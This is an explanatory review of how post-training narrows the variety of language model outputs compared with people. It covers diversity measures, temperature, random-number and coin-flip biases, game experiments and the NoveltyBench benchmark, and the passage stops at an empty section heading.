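# Output diversity of post-trained language models compared with human diversity

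## What is measured, and what it is compared with

The output diversity of a language model is how much its answers to one prompt vary. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Today's assistants still often give nearly the same answer each time. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city anywhere in the world. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this concentration on a few of many acceptable answers. The term comes from the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

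People given the same request usually answer differently. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that if you asked the next five people you met to name the best book, they would very likely name five different ones. The variety in such a group's answers is a human baseline. How far a model falls short of it depends on the measure, and a shortfall does not show whether the model has lost the missing answers or would still give them if prompted differently.

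### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model is first trained only to predict text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer, another question or part of a web page. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often in three stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes these stages for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage.

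The Olmo 3 base model learned from about six trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained the "Think" version on about 2.3 million example answers written by two other AI models, making similar answers more probable. Preference training followed, with about 200,000 pairs of answers. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. An older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate model to raters' choices and trains the assistant to write answers that this model scores highly. Olmo 3's last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers, a program checks them (for example, whether a sum is right or code runs correctly), and training makes the rewarded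 answers more likely.

Each stage can narrow the answers. SFT pulls a model toward the distribution of its examples, so examples in one manner produce a model with one manner. For preference training there is a formula. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the distribution at which it ideally arrives:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

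Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x before preference training, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Two jokes that start out equally likely stay that way if their rewards are equal, but if one joke's reward is higher by 3β, it ends up e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other. When β is small, a slight but steady preference for one joke is therefore enough to make the others rare. A checking program gives the same reward to every correct solution, but that reward does nothing to keep the model using a second correct method once the first works reliably.

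### Drawing an answer

A model does not pick a whole answer at once. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, asks the model for new probabilities and draws again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Users can sharpen or flatten each draw with a setting called temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines it by a formula that, for a token a with original probability q(a), comes to

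q_T(a) = q(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b q(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely token, which is always chosen at 0, and very high values make all tokens almost equally likely. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and "red" 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. A colour with an original probability of one in a million rises only to about one in 1,300.

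How much variety temperature adds depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities were to begin with. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared people's word associations with those of three models. People gave an average of 38.4 different first associations to a cue word. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased a Mistral model's average from 14.5 to 33.8, close to the human figure, but increased a Qwen model's only from 1.4 to 2.6.

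Raising the temperature also increases the risk of bad output. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined single steps of story writing in another Qwen model and found a few very likely tokens, followed by a long tail that mixed usable and unusable ones. A higher temperature shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the tail, and much of it goes to unusable tokens. The risk compounds over a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being bad, only 37% of hundred-token answers contain no bad token.

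### Measures of variety

To illustrate the measures, suppose ten people each name a colour. Four say blue, three red, two green and one yellow. A model asked the same question ten times answers blue nine times and red once.

| Measure | Ten people | Model, ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 4 | 2 |
| Collision probability, c | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Effective number, 1/c | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Vendi score, exact matches only | 3.6 | 1.4 |

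The number of distinct answers is the easiest measure to understand, but it ignores how evenly the responses are spread across those answers. A model that answers "blue" nine times and "red" once scores 2, and so does a model that gives each answer five times.

Collision probability, which takes the shares into account, is the chance that two independent answers are the same. It is c = Σp², where p is the share of each different answer. For the people this is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, and for the model 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The inverse, 1/c, is the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would give the same collision probability. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's to get the collision ratio, R = 0.82 / 0.30 = 2.7. An R of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the target's, a higher R means they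 vary too little, and a lower R means they vary too much.

However, ten answers is a small sample, and the calculation treats the observed shares as true probabilities. If no answer is paired with itself, the two values of c become 0.22 and 0.80, and R becomes 3.6. Rare answers also have little effect on c because the shares are squared (yellow contributes 0.01 of the 0.30). The value of c depends only on the shares, not on what the answers are. A model that said purple four times, orange three times, black twice and white once would have an R of exactly 1, even though the people named none of those colours.

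Colours are easy to match, but comparing jokes or advice requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Zhang and colleagues propose functional equivalence, under which two answers differ only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as the same. Measures that compare words miss this, because a paraphrase shares few words with its original, while opposite advice such as "take the job" and "do not take the job" shares most of its words. Karouzos and colleagues found this problem in stories by Olmo 3. From the base model to the finished Think model, an index of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

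That distance in meaning comes from embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors gives their similarity, and researchers usually average it over all pairs of answers. The average takes little compute and needs no categories, but very different sets of answers can have the same average. If ten answers consist of two ideas, each repeated five times, and the two ideas have a similarity of 0, the average over the 45 pairs is 0.44. Ten different answers have the same average if every pair has a similarity of 0.44, though a reader would find two ideas in the first set and ten in the second. Skobelev and colleagues also define a version of collision probability for graded similarity, but it cannot separate the two sets either, because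 it is also an average over pairs.

The Vendi score can distinguish the two sets. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), divide the table of similarities between all n answers by n, take the eigenvalues λ of the result (numbers that show how the variation spreads over independent directions) and compute exp(−Σ λ log λ). The score runs from 1, for identical answers, to n, for completely dissimilar ones. It is 2 for the set with two repeated ideas and 6 for the set of ten.

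Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying only the number of categories, the evenness of their shares, or the distance between them. Average pairwise distance ranked collections of Wikipedia sentences only about half as well as it had ranked simulated data, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score did better, but no measure reliably tracked all three properties. Results also depended on the embedding model. Average pairwise distance tracked evenness poorly with one model and well with another, and embeddings from a model built to detect style did not capture variety in meaning at all. A single similarity figure is therefore safest for comparing sets of answers embedded with the same model.

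Diversity measures can be checked against human judgement. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had people label 105 pairs of answers as the same or meaningfully different. Vocabulary measures correlated with the majority verdict at 0.63 and embedding distance at 0.78. AI judges that were told which kind of difference mattered for each task reached 0.90 to 0.94. The study was small, with 11 people labelling each pair under each set of instructions, and all the answers came from GPT-4o.

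None of these measures accounts for quality, so a model that sometimes answers "Tuesday" to the question about colours scores as more diverse on all of them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore count diversity only among valid answers and report the share of valid answers separately.

### Four things to compare a model with

The model with nine blues and one red has an R of 2.7 when compared with the ten people. Compared with one person who says blue every time (collision probability c = 1), its R is 0.82, so it looks slightly too varied. Its R is 3.3 against a fair draw from four colours (c = 0.25) and would be 4.1 against a base model with c = 0.20.

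Models are usually compared with a group of people, and the result depends on who is in the group. The eight people who answered the prompts for NoveltyBench all co-wrote the paper and worked or studied at one institution, so Zhang and colleagues expect them to understate human variety. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) defends comparing one model with many people by arguing that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model, so a narrow model can narrow the thinking of everyone who relies on it.

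A model's outputs can also be compared with one person's repeated answers to the same question. Someone with a favourite car will probably name it every time they are asked, while a population will name many cars. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) suggests that prompting one model repeatedly is more like questioning one person repeatedly than like surveying many people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) takes a similar view, based on an experiment in which people and a model rated a described person's ability. At temperature 1, the model chose the top of the scale in every trial that used the word "only". The paper treats variation between runs as noise around one fixed judgement, and variation between people as real differences in interpretation. Almost nobody measures one person's repeated answers directly,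 because a person remembers their last answer and a model in a fresh conversation does not.

Comparing an assistant with its base model shows only what post-training changed, because the two share their initial training. Some of that change is deliberate. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on the website gwern.net, points out that the whole purpose of an assistant is to stop behaving like a base model, and that much of the measured loss of diversity is therefore desired. The essay also expresses scepticism about human baselines, because models' abilities differ so much from people's.

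For some prompts, the ideal distribution of answers can be calculated. A fair 20-sided die has a collision probability of 0.05, and the safe strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses tasks of this sort. These ideals are exact, but they don't describe how people answer. When the eight NoveltyBench authors each made up a roll of a 20-sided die, nobody chose a number below 7. Eight real rolls would all be 7 or higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a human bias toward high numbers.

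### How much variety a task calls for

More diversity is not always better. Jain and colleagues sort prompts into eight types, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference between answers. A model should give the one right answer to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" every time, but "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. Answers to a question about the number of divisors of 196 can differ in method but not in result, while riddles can differ in nearly everything. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, adds that a single prompt can require both consistency and variety. For example, answers about severe chronic pain should agree on verified facts and dangerous doses but cover a wide range of treatments.

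Variety can also appear across separate answers or within a single one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism in models. Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers match the distribution of views in a population; under steerable pluralism, it takes a particular view on request; and under Overton pluralism, it sets out the whole range of reasonable views in a single answer. All the measures above compare separate answers, so they record a move from distributional to Overton pluralism as a loss of diversity.

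*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found such a move in Meta's Llama 2. On contested questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the assistant's averaged 412. The assistant's answers to the same question were more alike (a word overlap of 0.36, against 0.17 for the base model), but far more of them presented both sides. On open-ended questions from online forums, GPT-4 rated most of what the base model mentioned and the assistant left out as unhelpful. This is a good explanation for part of the lost variety in informative answers. It explains little of the loss in stories or random numbers, where ten plots or ten rolls cannot merge into one reply.

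### Changed, or suppressed but recoverable

Suppose that the base model named colours in the same proportions as the ten people, and that the assistant made from it says blue nine times out of ten and never green or yellow. One explanation is that post-training has changed the model so that it no longer holds the original spread in any usable form. Another is that the spread is suppressed but recoverable, and the usual prompt doesn't bring it out. Post-training alters the model's parameters in both cases, but the two explanations predict different results when someone tries to get green and yellow back.

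Ordinary sampling is the weakest test. If the missing colours return after more draws or at a moderately higher temperature, they were still there. If they do not return, either account may be right, because an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has only an even chance of appearing in about 700 draws.

Changing the prompt is a better test of whether the spread of answers has been suppressed or lost. Some rewording should restore the spread if it is only suppressed, whereas every rewording should produce a narrow set of answers or nonsense if it is gone. Lake and colleagues argue that if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, the model has that capacity. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that different prompts collapse to different modes, which is a reason to expect that rewording can restore the spread. A request for one joke gets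 the most typical joke, whereas a request for five jokes with their probabilities gets something like a typical distribution of jokes. The prompt must not supply the missing answers, because a model that says "green" when told to has shown only that it can follow instructions.

Studies disagree less on this point than they seem to. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights and that changes at the time of use alone cannot repair it. They stopped Olmo 3 from writing out its reasoning before it answered, and variety did not return. This is good evidence that the reasoning format is not the cause, but it does not show how asking for several different answers would affect variety.

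A small amount of retraining is a deeper test of whether variety is suppressed or lost. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found, in small artificial tasks, that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over intact abilities, which a few more training steps can revive. Suppressed variety should return about as quickly. Lost variety should take as long to restore as it would take to teach a model that never had it, so the test needs such a model for comparison. If no method restores the variety, that is evidence that it was lost, but the strength of the evidence depends on which methods were tried.

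A model can regain variety and still not distribute its answers as people do. Asked for a list of colours, it might give blue, red, green and yellow once each. The collision probability is then 0.25 and R is 0.83, so the list is more varied than the ten people's answers, but it does not reflect that people say blue four times as often as yellow. Skobelev and colleagues prove that if a model is close to the human distribution in KL divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions, its collision probability must also be close to the human one. The reverse does not hold, as the purple and orange answers showed. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found the same problem with an OLMo model. A temperature of about 1.9 raised the entropy of its text, another measure of spread, to that of the training data, but the distributions still did not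 match, and less of the text fell within the range of the real continuations.

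## Random numbers, simple games and poems

West and Potts used random numbers, games and poems to study the effect of post-training. They compared the base model of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, with four post-trained versions of it, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three versions came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe: Tulu-SFT had only supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO added preference training, and Tulu-Full then added reinforcement learning. The fourth, Llama-Instruct, is Meta's own assistant. The base model sometimes needed a slightly different prompt, so post-training may not account for every difference.

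### One number at a time

West and Potts repeatedly asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely, until they had 1,500 valid answers from each. A fair source would give each number about 136 times. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models came much closer to an even spread, but 7 was their most common answer too. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened a preference that the base models already had.

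The measure of unevenness was the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is how often a number appeared and E is how often it should have appeared. With 11 numbers, a fair source gets an average score of 10, whatever the sample size. A source that gave 7 half the time and the other ten numbers equally often would score about 3,000 over 1,500 answers. The base models scored higher than a true random sample, and the post-trained models scored roughly ten or more times higher than the base models. Tulu-SFT was the most even of the four and Llama-Instruct the least. Every 70B model was less even than its 8B counterpart.

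Raising the temperature did not fix this. For each 8B post-trained model, West and Potts looked for a temperature at which its next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers it generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added randomness produced text that was not a valid answer.

The results above all come from one family of models. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) tested 15 pairs of base and post-trained models from several companies, and calculated the probability of every integer directly instead of counting samples. Ansari then measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make every integer equally likely. This distance was larger after post-training in all 15 pairs. For numbers from 1 to 30, the smallest increase was from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was from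 0.135 to 0.966, in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google that gave 17 with a probability above 0.999 after post-training. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Ansari switched off reasoning (text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers).

The number 7 was the top answer for the range 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 tests of post-trained models and in 11 of 16 tests of base models. The favourites varied more on longer ranges. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite was 42, which led in only 13 of the 33 tests. Post-training made every model concentrate its answers, but the base model's preferences did not predict which numbers would gain probability. In the range 1 to 30, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs of base and post-trained models and fell in five. The wording of the prompt also matters. When Ansari asked for a random integer, Qwen3-8B, a model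 from Alibaba, put more than 95% of its probability on 17. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) asked for "a number between 1 and 30" and found the same model split between 15 (0.53) and 17 (0.47).

More training is not enough to cause the narrowing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models five target distributions, including a fair coin and an even choice from 1 to 5. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average distance from the target rose at every stage:

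| OLMo 2 stage | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Jang and colleagues also tested a Qwen2.5 model that was trained on trillions of further tokens, mostly code, but not on instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the assistant made from the same base model reached 0.540. A Mistral assistant whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF also did much worse than its base model (0.45 against 0.20), so preference training cannot be the only cause of the larger distances.

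### Ten numbers in one reply

West and Potts also asked each model for ten random numbers in a single reply, so that it could take its earlier numbers into account. The totals became much more even. These are the chi-squared values, for which a fair source would average 10:

| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 |
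| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

At 70B, all three Tulu models look more uniform than the base model, largely because they avoid repeats, which a random process does not do. Ten fair draws from 11 numbers contain 6.8 different numbers on average, so about three of the ten repeat an earlier one. Three repeats was the most common result for random draws and for the two base models. For every post-trained model, the most common result was no repeats, which happens by chance about once in 650 sequences.

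Avoiding repeats evens out the totals because each sequence then contains almost every number once. A program that shuffled the 11 numbers and read out the first ten would average a chi-squared value of 1, far below the 10 expected from a fair source. But anyone who had seen the first nine numbers could narrow the tenth to two possibilities. Llama-Instruct, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full were also predictable in another way, as the number they gave depended heavily on its position in the sequence. The chi-squared value for the totals does not measure either kind of predictability.

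### Rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek

In some games a predictable player loses, so the safe strategy is to choose each move at random with set probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities before every round and played whatever beat the model's most likely move. If a model gives rock a probability of 0.5 and the other moves 0.25 each, the program plays paper. The model then loses half the rounds, ties a quarter and wins a quarter, for a net score of −25.

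In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
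| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in both games and at both sizes, though they were well short of the ideal. In rock-paper-scissors, their most likely move usually had a probability near 0.5, when it should have been a third. The 70B Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds. All the post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which resembles the way people grow more confident after doing well. These scores show how much a model could lose to an opponent who knew its probabilities. An ordinary opponent cannot see them, but could learn the model's habits by playing it many times.

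### A small poetry contest

In the last experiment, on originality, West and Potts had the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they took five poems per model and showed people random pairs. People judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred, with separate comparisons for each question. Each combination of topic and question was a contest among 15 poems, making 12 contests and 720 comparisons in all.

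| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests about once in 81 attempts. Its four wins suggest that it is more original, but each win depends on a single poem, and no human poets took part. The judges tended to prefer more pleasant poems (an average rank correlation of 0.34), but their preferences were almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). Developers who train on such preferences would therefore reward pleasant poems and gain little originality.

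The contest measured how original the poems were, but not how much each poet's poems differed from one another. The published poems give a little evidence about this. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", and four of them begin with "Softly darkness". The base model's five poems have five different openings, though its median poem ranked only 10.5th out of 15 for preference.

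### People are poor randomizers too

People do not choose numbers evenly either. Ansari describes an experiment in which the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Together with three earlier studies, the experiment covered 1,770 people, of whom 28.4% chose 7. Another 166 people chose a number from 20 to 29, and 27.7% of them said 27.

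Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous. That leaves 7, because 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is in the middle, and the other digits belong to familiar groups such as 2, 4, 6, 8 or 3, 6, 9. Post-trained models fit this theory only partly. They almost never give the first or last number in a range, but they do not avoid the middle. Unlike base models, they also avoid round numbers, which the theory does not mention.

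A model can share people's favourite number and still give much less varied answers than people do. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random integer from 1 to 10, and it gave 7 in 97% of 200 calls. Among people, 28.4% chose 7 and no other number was more popular, so their collision probability was between about 0.14 and 0.26, depending on how the rest divided their choices. GPT-4o's was about 0.94, which puts the collision ratio, R, between 3.6 and 6.8. The effective number of answers was four to seven for people and barely more than one for GPT-4o. People answered with the first number that came to mind, while the model had to choose at random, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

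Coin flips allow a closer comparison, because psychologists have often asked people to invent whole sequences. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, by Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), compared six models with this earlier research. People start their sequences with heads about 80% of the time. At temperature 1, the models answered heads 81% to 100% of the time when asked to flip one fair coin. People also switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a real coin. Most of the models averaged around five switches in eight flips, or about 70% of the seven possible switches. Both people and models produced fewer long runs than a fair coin would.

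This comparison also avoids the problem of comparing one model with a crowd, since each human sequence comes from one person and each model sequence from one reply. The models were still more regular than people. Van Koevering and Kleinberg used a statistical method to predict the eighth flip from the previous seven. For a fair coin, the average squared error is 0.25, the same as always predicting a 50% chance of heads. The best method in earlier research had an error slightly above 0.24 on human sequences, so people's biases made their flips only a little easier to predict. The error was lower for most models, especially at low temperatures. Llama 3 began 97.4% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin does one time in 16.

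The models probably did not copy these sequences from their training data, because Van Koevering and Kleinberg found hardly any written-out coin flips in large collections of web text. When the answer had no spaces between the letters, Llama 3's rate of switching between heads and tails fell from 65% to 38%. A fair coin would switch 50% of the time on average.

### What newer models do

Models released since then are no better at making a single random choice. *Bongard* (2026) asked eight chat models for the outcomes of fair random events, 40 times each. Four of them (Grok 4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) chose heads every time they were asked to flip a coin. When asked to roll a ten-sided die, seven of the eight models answered 7 in at least 95% of trials.

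Some new models favour tails. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models for 50 coin tosses in each of four languages, without reasoning. In English, GPT-5.1 gave heads 84% of the time and Qwen 3.6 Plus 32%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave tails every time. GPT-5.1 was close to fair in Chinese, at 54% to 46%, but almost always gave the same side in French and Spanish, so a bias measured with one English prompt may not hold in another language. Asked for a random integer from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave the same number, and most of the other models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives.

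Recent models still match a requested distribution better when they give many numbers in one reply than when they give each number in a separate conversation. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When the models gave 1,000 numbers in separate conversations, ten of the 11 failed a statistical test on every distribution. When they gave 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed 40% of the tests and the median model 7%. The tests are strict, and a group of people would almost certainly fail most of them too. But the bias affects practical tasks. When GPT-4o was told to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer placed evenly among A, B, C and D, it put 46.8% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D.

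Reasoning, which a model could use to calculate a choice, has so far helped unevenly. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) gave five models target probabilities and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, to measure how far the models' choices fell from those targets. With nine options of unequal probability, GPT-4o scored 0.290 and DeepSeek-V3 0.297, while the reasoning models o4-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored 0.062, 0.138 and 0.261. On a fair two-way choice, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 (0.036 against 0.006). Instructing the models to write a random string first and calculate the choice from it removed most of the error in nearly every case. Reasoning is not the source of the problem either. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the failures remained when reasoning was switched off, and that Qwen3-8B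 then gave only the number 42.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models with reasoning, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a game that economists had already run with people. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), and the second wants to avoid a match. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on Top. In theory, this player should still choose Top half the time, because the second player could exploit any other mix. But when the prize was eight times the basic amount, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In the original experiment, 96% of people chose Top.

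Here the models were about as concentrated as the people. A large prize gives everyone the same reason to choose Top, even though choosing it goes against the theory. The models' narrowness was easier to see when the prizes for matching on Top and Bottom were equal. The six models then chose whichever option the prompt listed first in at least 96% of replies. Foster had switched the order in half the prompts, so the totals looked like a fair mix, with Top and Bottom each near 50%.

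Foster also removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability. None did so reliably, even when they could see their earlier choices. Access to a tool that returned random numbers brought their choices much closer to the stated probability. In the game, however, most of the models still chose probabilities that an opponent could exploit, because the tool only helps carry out a mixed strategy and the models had to choose the mixture themselves.

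## NoveltyBench: eight people against eight samples

Unlike a die roll, a request for a joke, a car recommendation or a name for a horse has no mathematically ideal distribution of answers, so the natural standard is what people answer. Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built NoveltyBench to compare models with that standard. They had examined 67 papers that introduced benchmarks at two machine-learning conferences and found that more than 90% judged a model by a single answer to each question. Such tests do not penalize a model for giving everyone the same good answer.

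### Prompts and human answers

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, called the curated set, in four categories: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing ("Tell me a riddle") and opinions ("What's the best car to get in 2023?"). Eight people each answered all 100.

The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues first removed inappropriate prompts and reduced the number from a few heavy users, who would have skewed the set toward topics such as anime. GPT-4o then selected prompts that allow different answers, and its choices matched human labels in 85 of 100 cases. The selected prompts include "How can I learn to code?" and a request for a story about a wizard sent back in time. NoveltyBench has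 no human answers to the WildChat prompts, so every comparison with people uses the curated set.

Later users of the curated set have found weaknesses in it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, dropped eight of the 100 prompts, four because they ask for several answers at once and four because they do not have more than one correct answer. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) says that the prompts are simple and often produce short answers with little room to vary.

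When asked to "Name one person who won the Fields Medal", a leading prize in mathematics, the eight people gave seven different names, and only Maryam Mirzakhani came up twice. Of the five GPT-4o answers that Zhang and colleagues print, four are Mirzakhani and one is Terence Tao.

The eight human answers form 28 pairs, one of which matches, so the collision probability is about 0.04. GPT-4o's five answers form ten pairs, six of which match, so its collision probability is 0.6. The collision ratio, R, is therefore about 17. This figure is unstable with so few answers, and one more matching human pair would have halved it.

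The paper prints answers to three other prompts as well:

| Prompt | Different answers, eight people | Matching pairs | Different answers, five GPT-4o samples | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Fields Medal winner | 7 | 1 of 28 | 2 | 6 of 10 |
| A name for a dappled-gray filly | 8 | 0 of 28 | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| A roll of a 20-sided die | 7 | 1 of 28 | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| The best car to get in 2023 | 8 | 0 of 28 | 1 | 10 of 10 |

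Across the four prompts, 2 of 112 pairs of human answers match, compared with 20 of 40 pairs of GPT-4o answers. Zhang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Counting different answers can also overstate diversity. GPT-4o gave four different numbers in five die rolls, but all of them lay between 13 and 17. Five rolls of a fair die fall within a span of five numbers only about 1% of the time.

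### Sorting answers into classes

Riddles and stories are harder to match than names and numbers. To judge functional equivalence automatically, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by hand. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, on 1,000 of the pairs and kept 100 for testing. DeBERTa agreed with the human labels better than standard measures of text overlap and two OpenAI models trained on the same pairs did.

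The classifier sorts a set of answers into classes one at a time:

1. The first answer starts a class.
2. The classifier compares the next answer with a randomly chosen member of each existing class.
3. If it finds a match, the answer joins the first matching class. If it finds none, the answer starts a new class.
4. After k answers, the number of classes is the score, distinct_k.

If the classifier makes no mistakes on the Fields Medal answers, distinct_8 is 7 for the people and distinct_5 is 2 for GPT-4o.

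It does make mistakes, and the paper gives two figures for how many. The main text puts its accuracy at 79% and the appendix at 71%. Both passages report the same F1 score of 0.811, a measure that combines how many true matches a classifier finds with how many of its claimed matches are true. The F1 score shows which accuracy is more likely to be right. For a test with E errors and M correctly identified matches,

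F1 = 2M / (2M + E)

The 71% accuracy is probably a misprint, because it doesn't fit an F1 of 0.811 on 100 test pairs. An accuracy of 71% means 29 errors, and no whole number of correct matches then gives 0.811 (62 gives 0.810 and 63 gives 0.813). An accuracy of 79% means 21 errors, and 45 correct matches then give 90/111, or 0.811. Liu and colleagues tested the classifier on 100 pairs from a different collection of prompts and measured an accuracy of 88% and an F1 of 0.735.

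An error rate of about one pair in five can distort the count considerably, because the classifier compares each new answer with every existing class. If it were wrong on 20% of pairs, independently, ten identical answers would produce about 2.0 classes on average, and ten completely different answers would produce only about 5.5. Some models score above 5.5, so the real errors must be rarer on clear cases or cluster together. Still, distinct_k is safer for ranking models than as a literal count of ideas.

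The classifier may also treat human and model answers differently. All of its training pairs came from models, which tend to answer in full sentences, while many of the human answers are one or two words long. The 79% accuracy applies only to model text.

Long stories cause another difficulty. *GENIE* (2026) reports that existing measures that give a story one overall score either pick up properties other than novelty or react to wording. It introduces a measure that scores plot, setting, style and other features separately. To test it, the researchers rewrote stories to change one feature, and also paraphrased stories without changing their content. The new measure responded to the first kind of edit and ignored the second, as a good measure of content should.

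### Counting only useful differences

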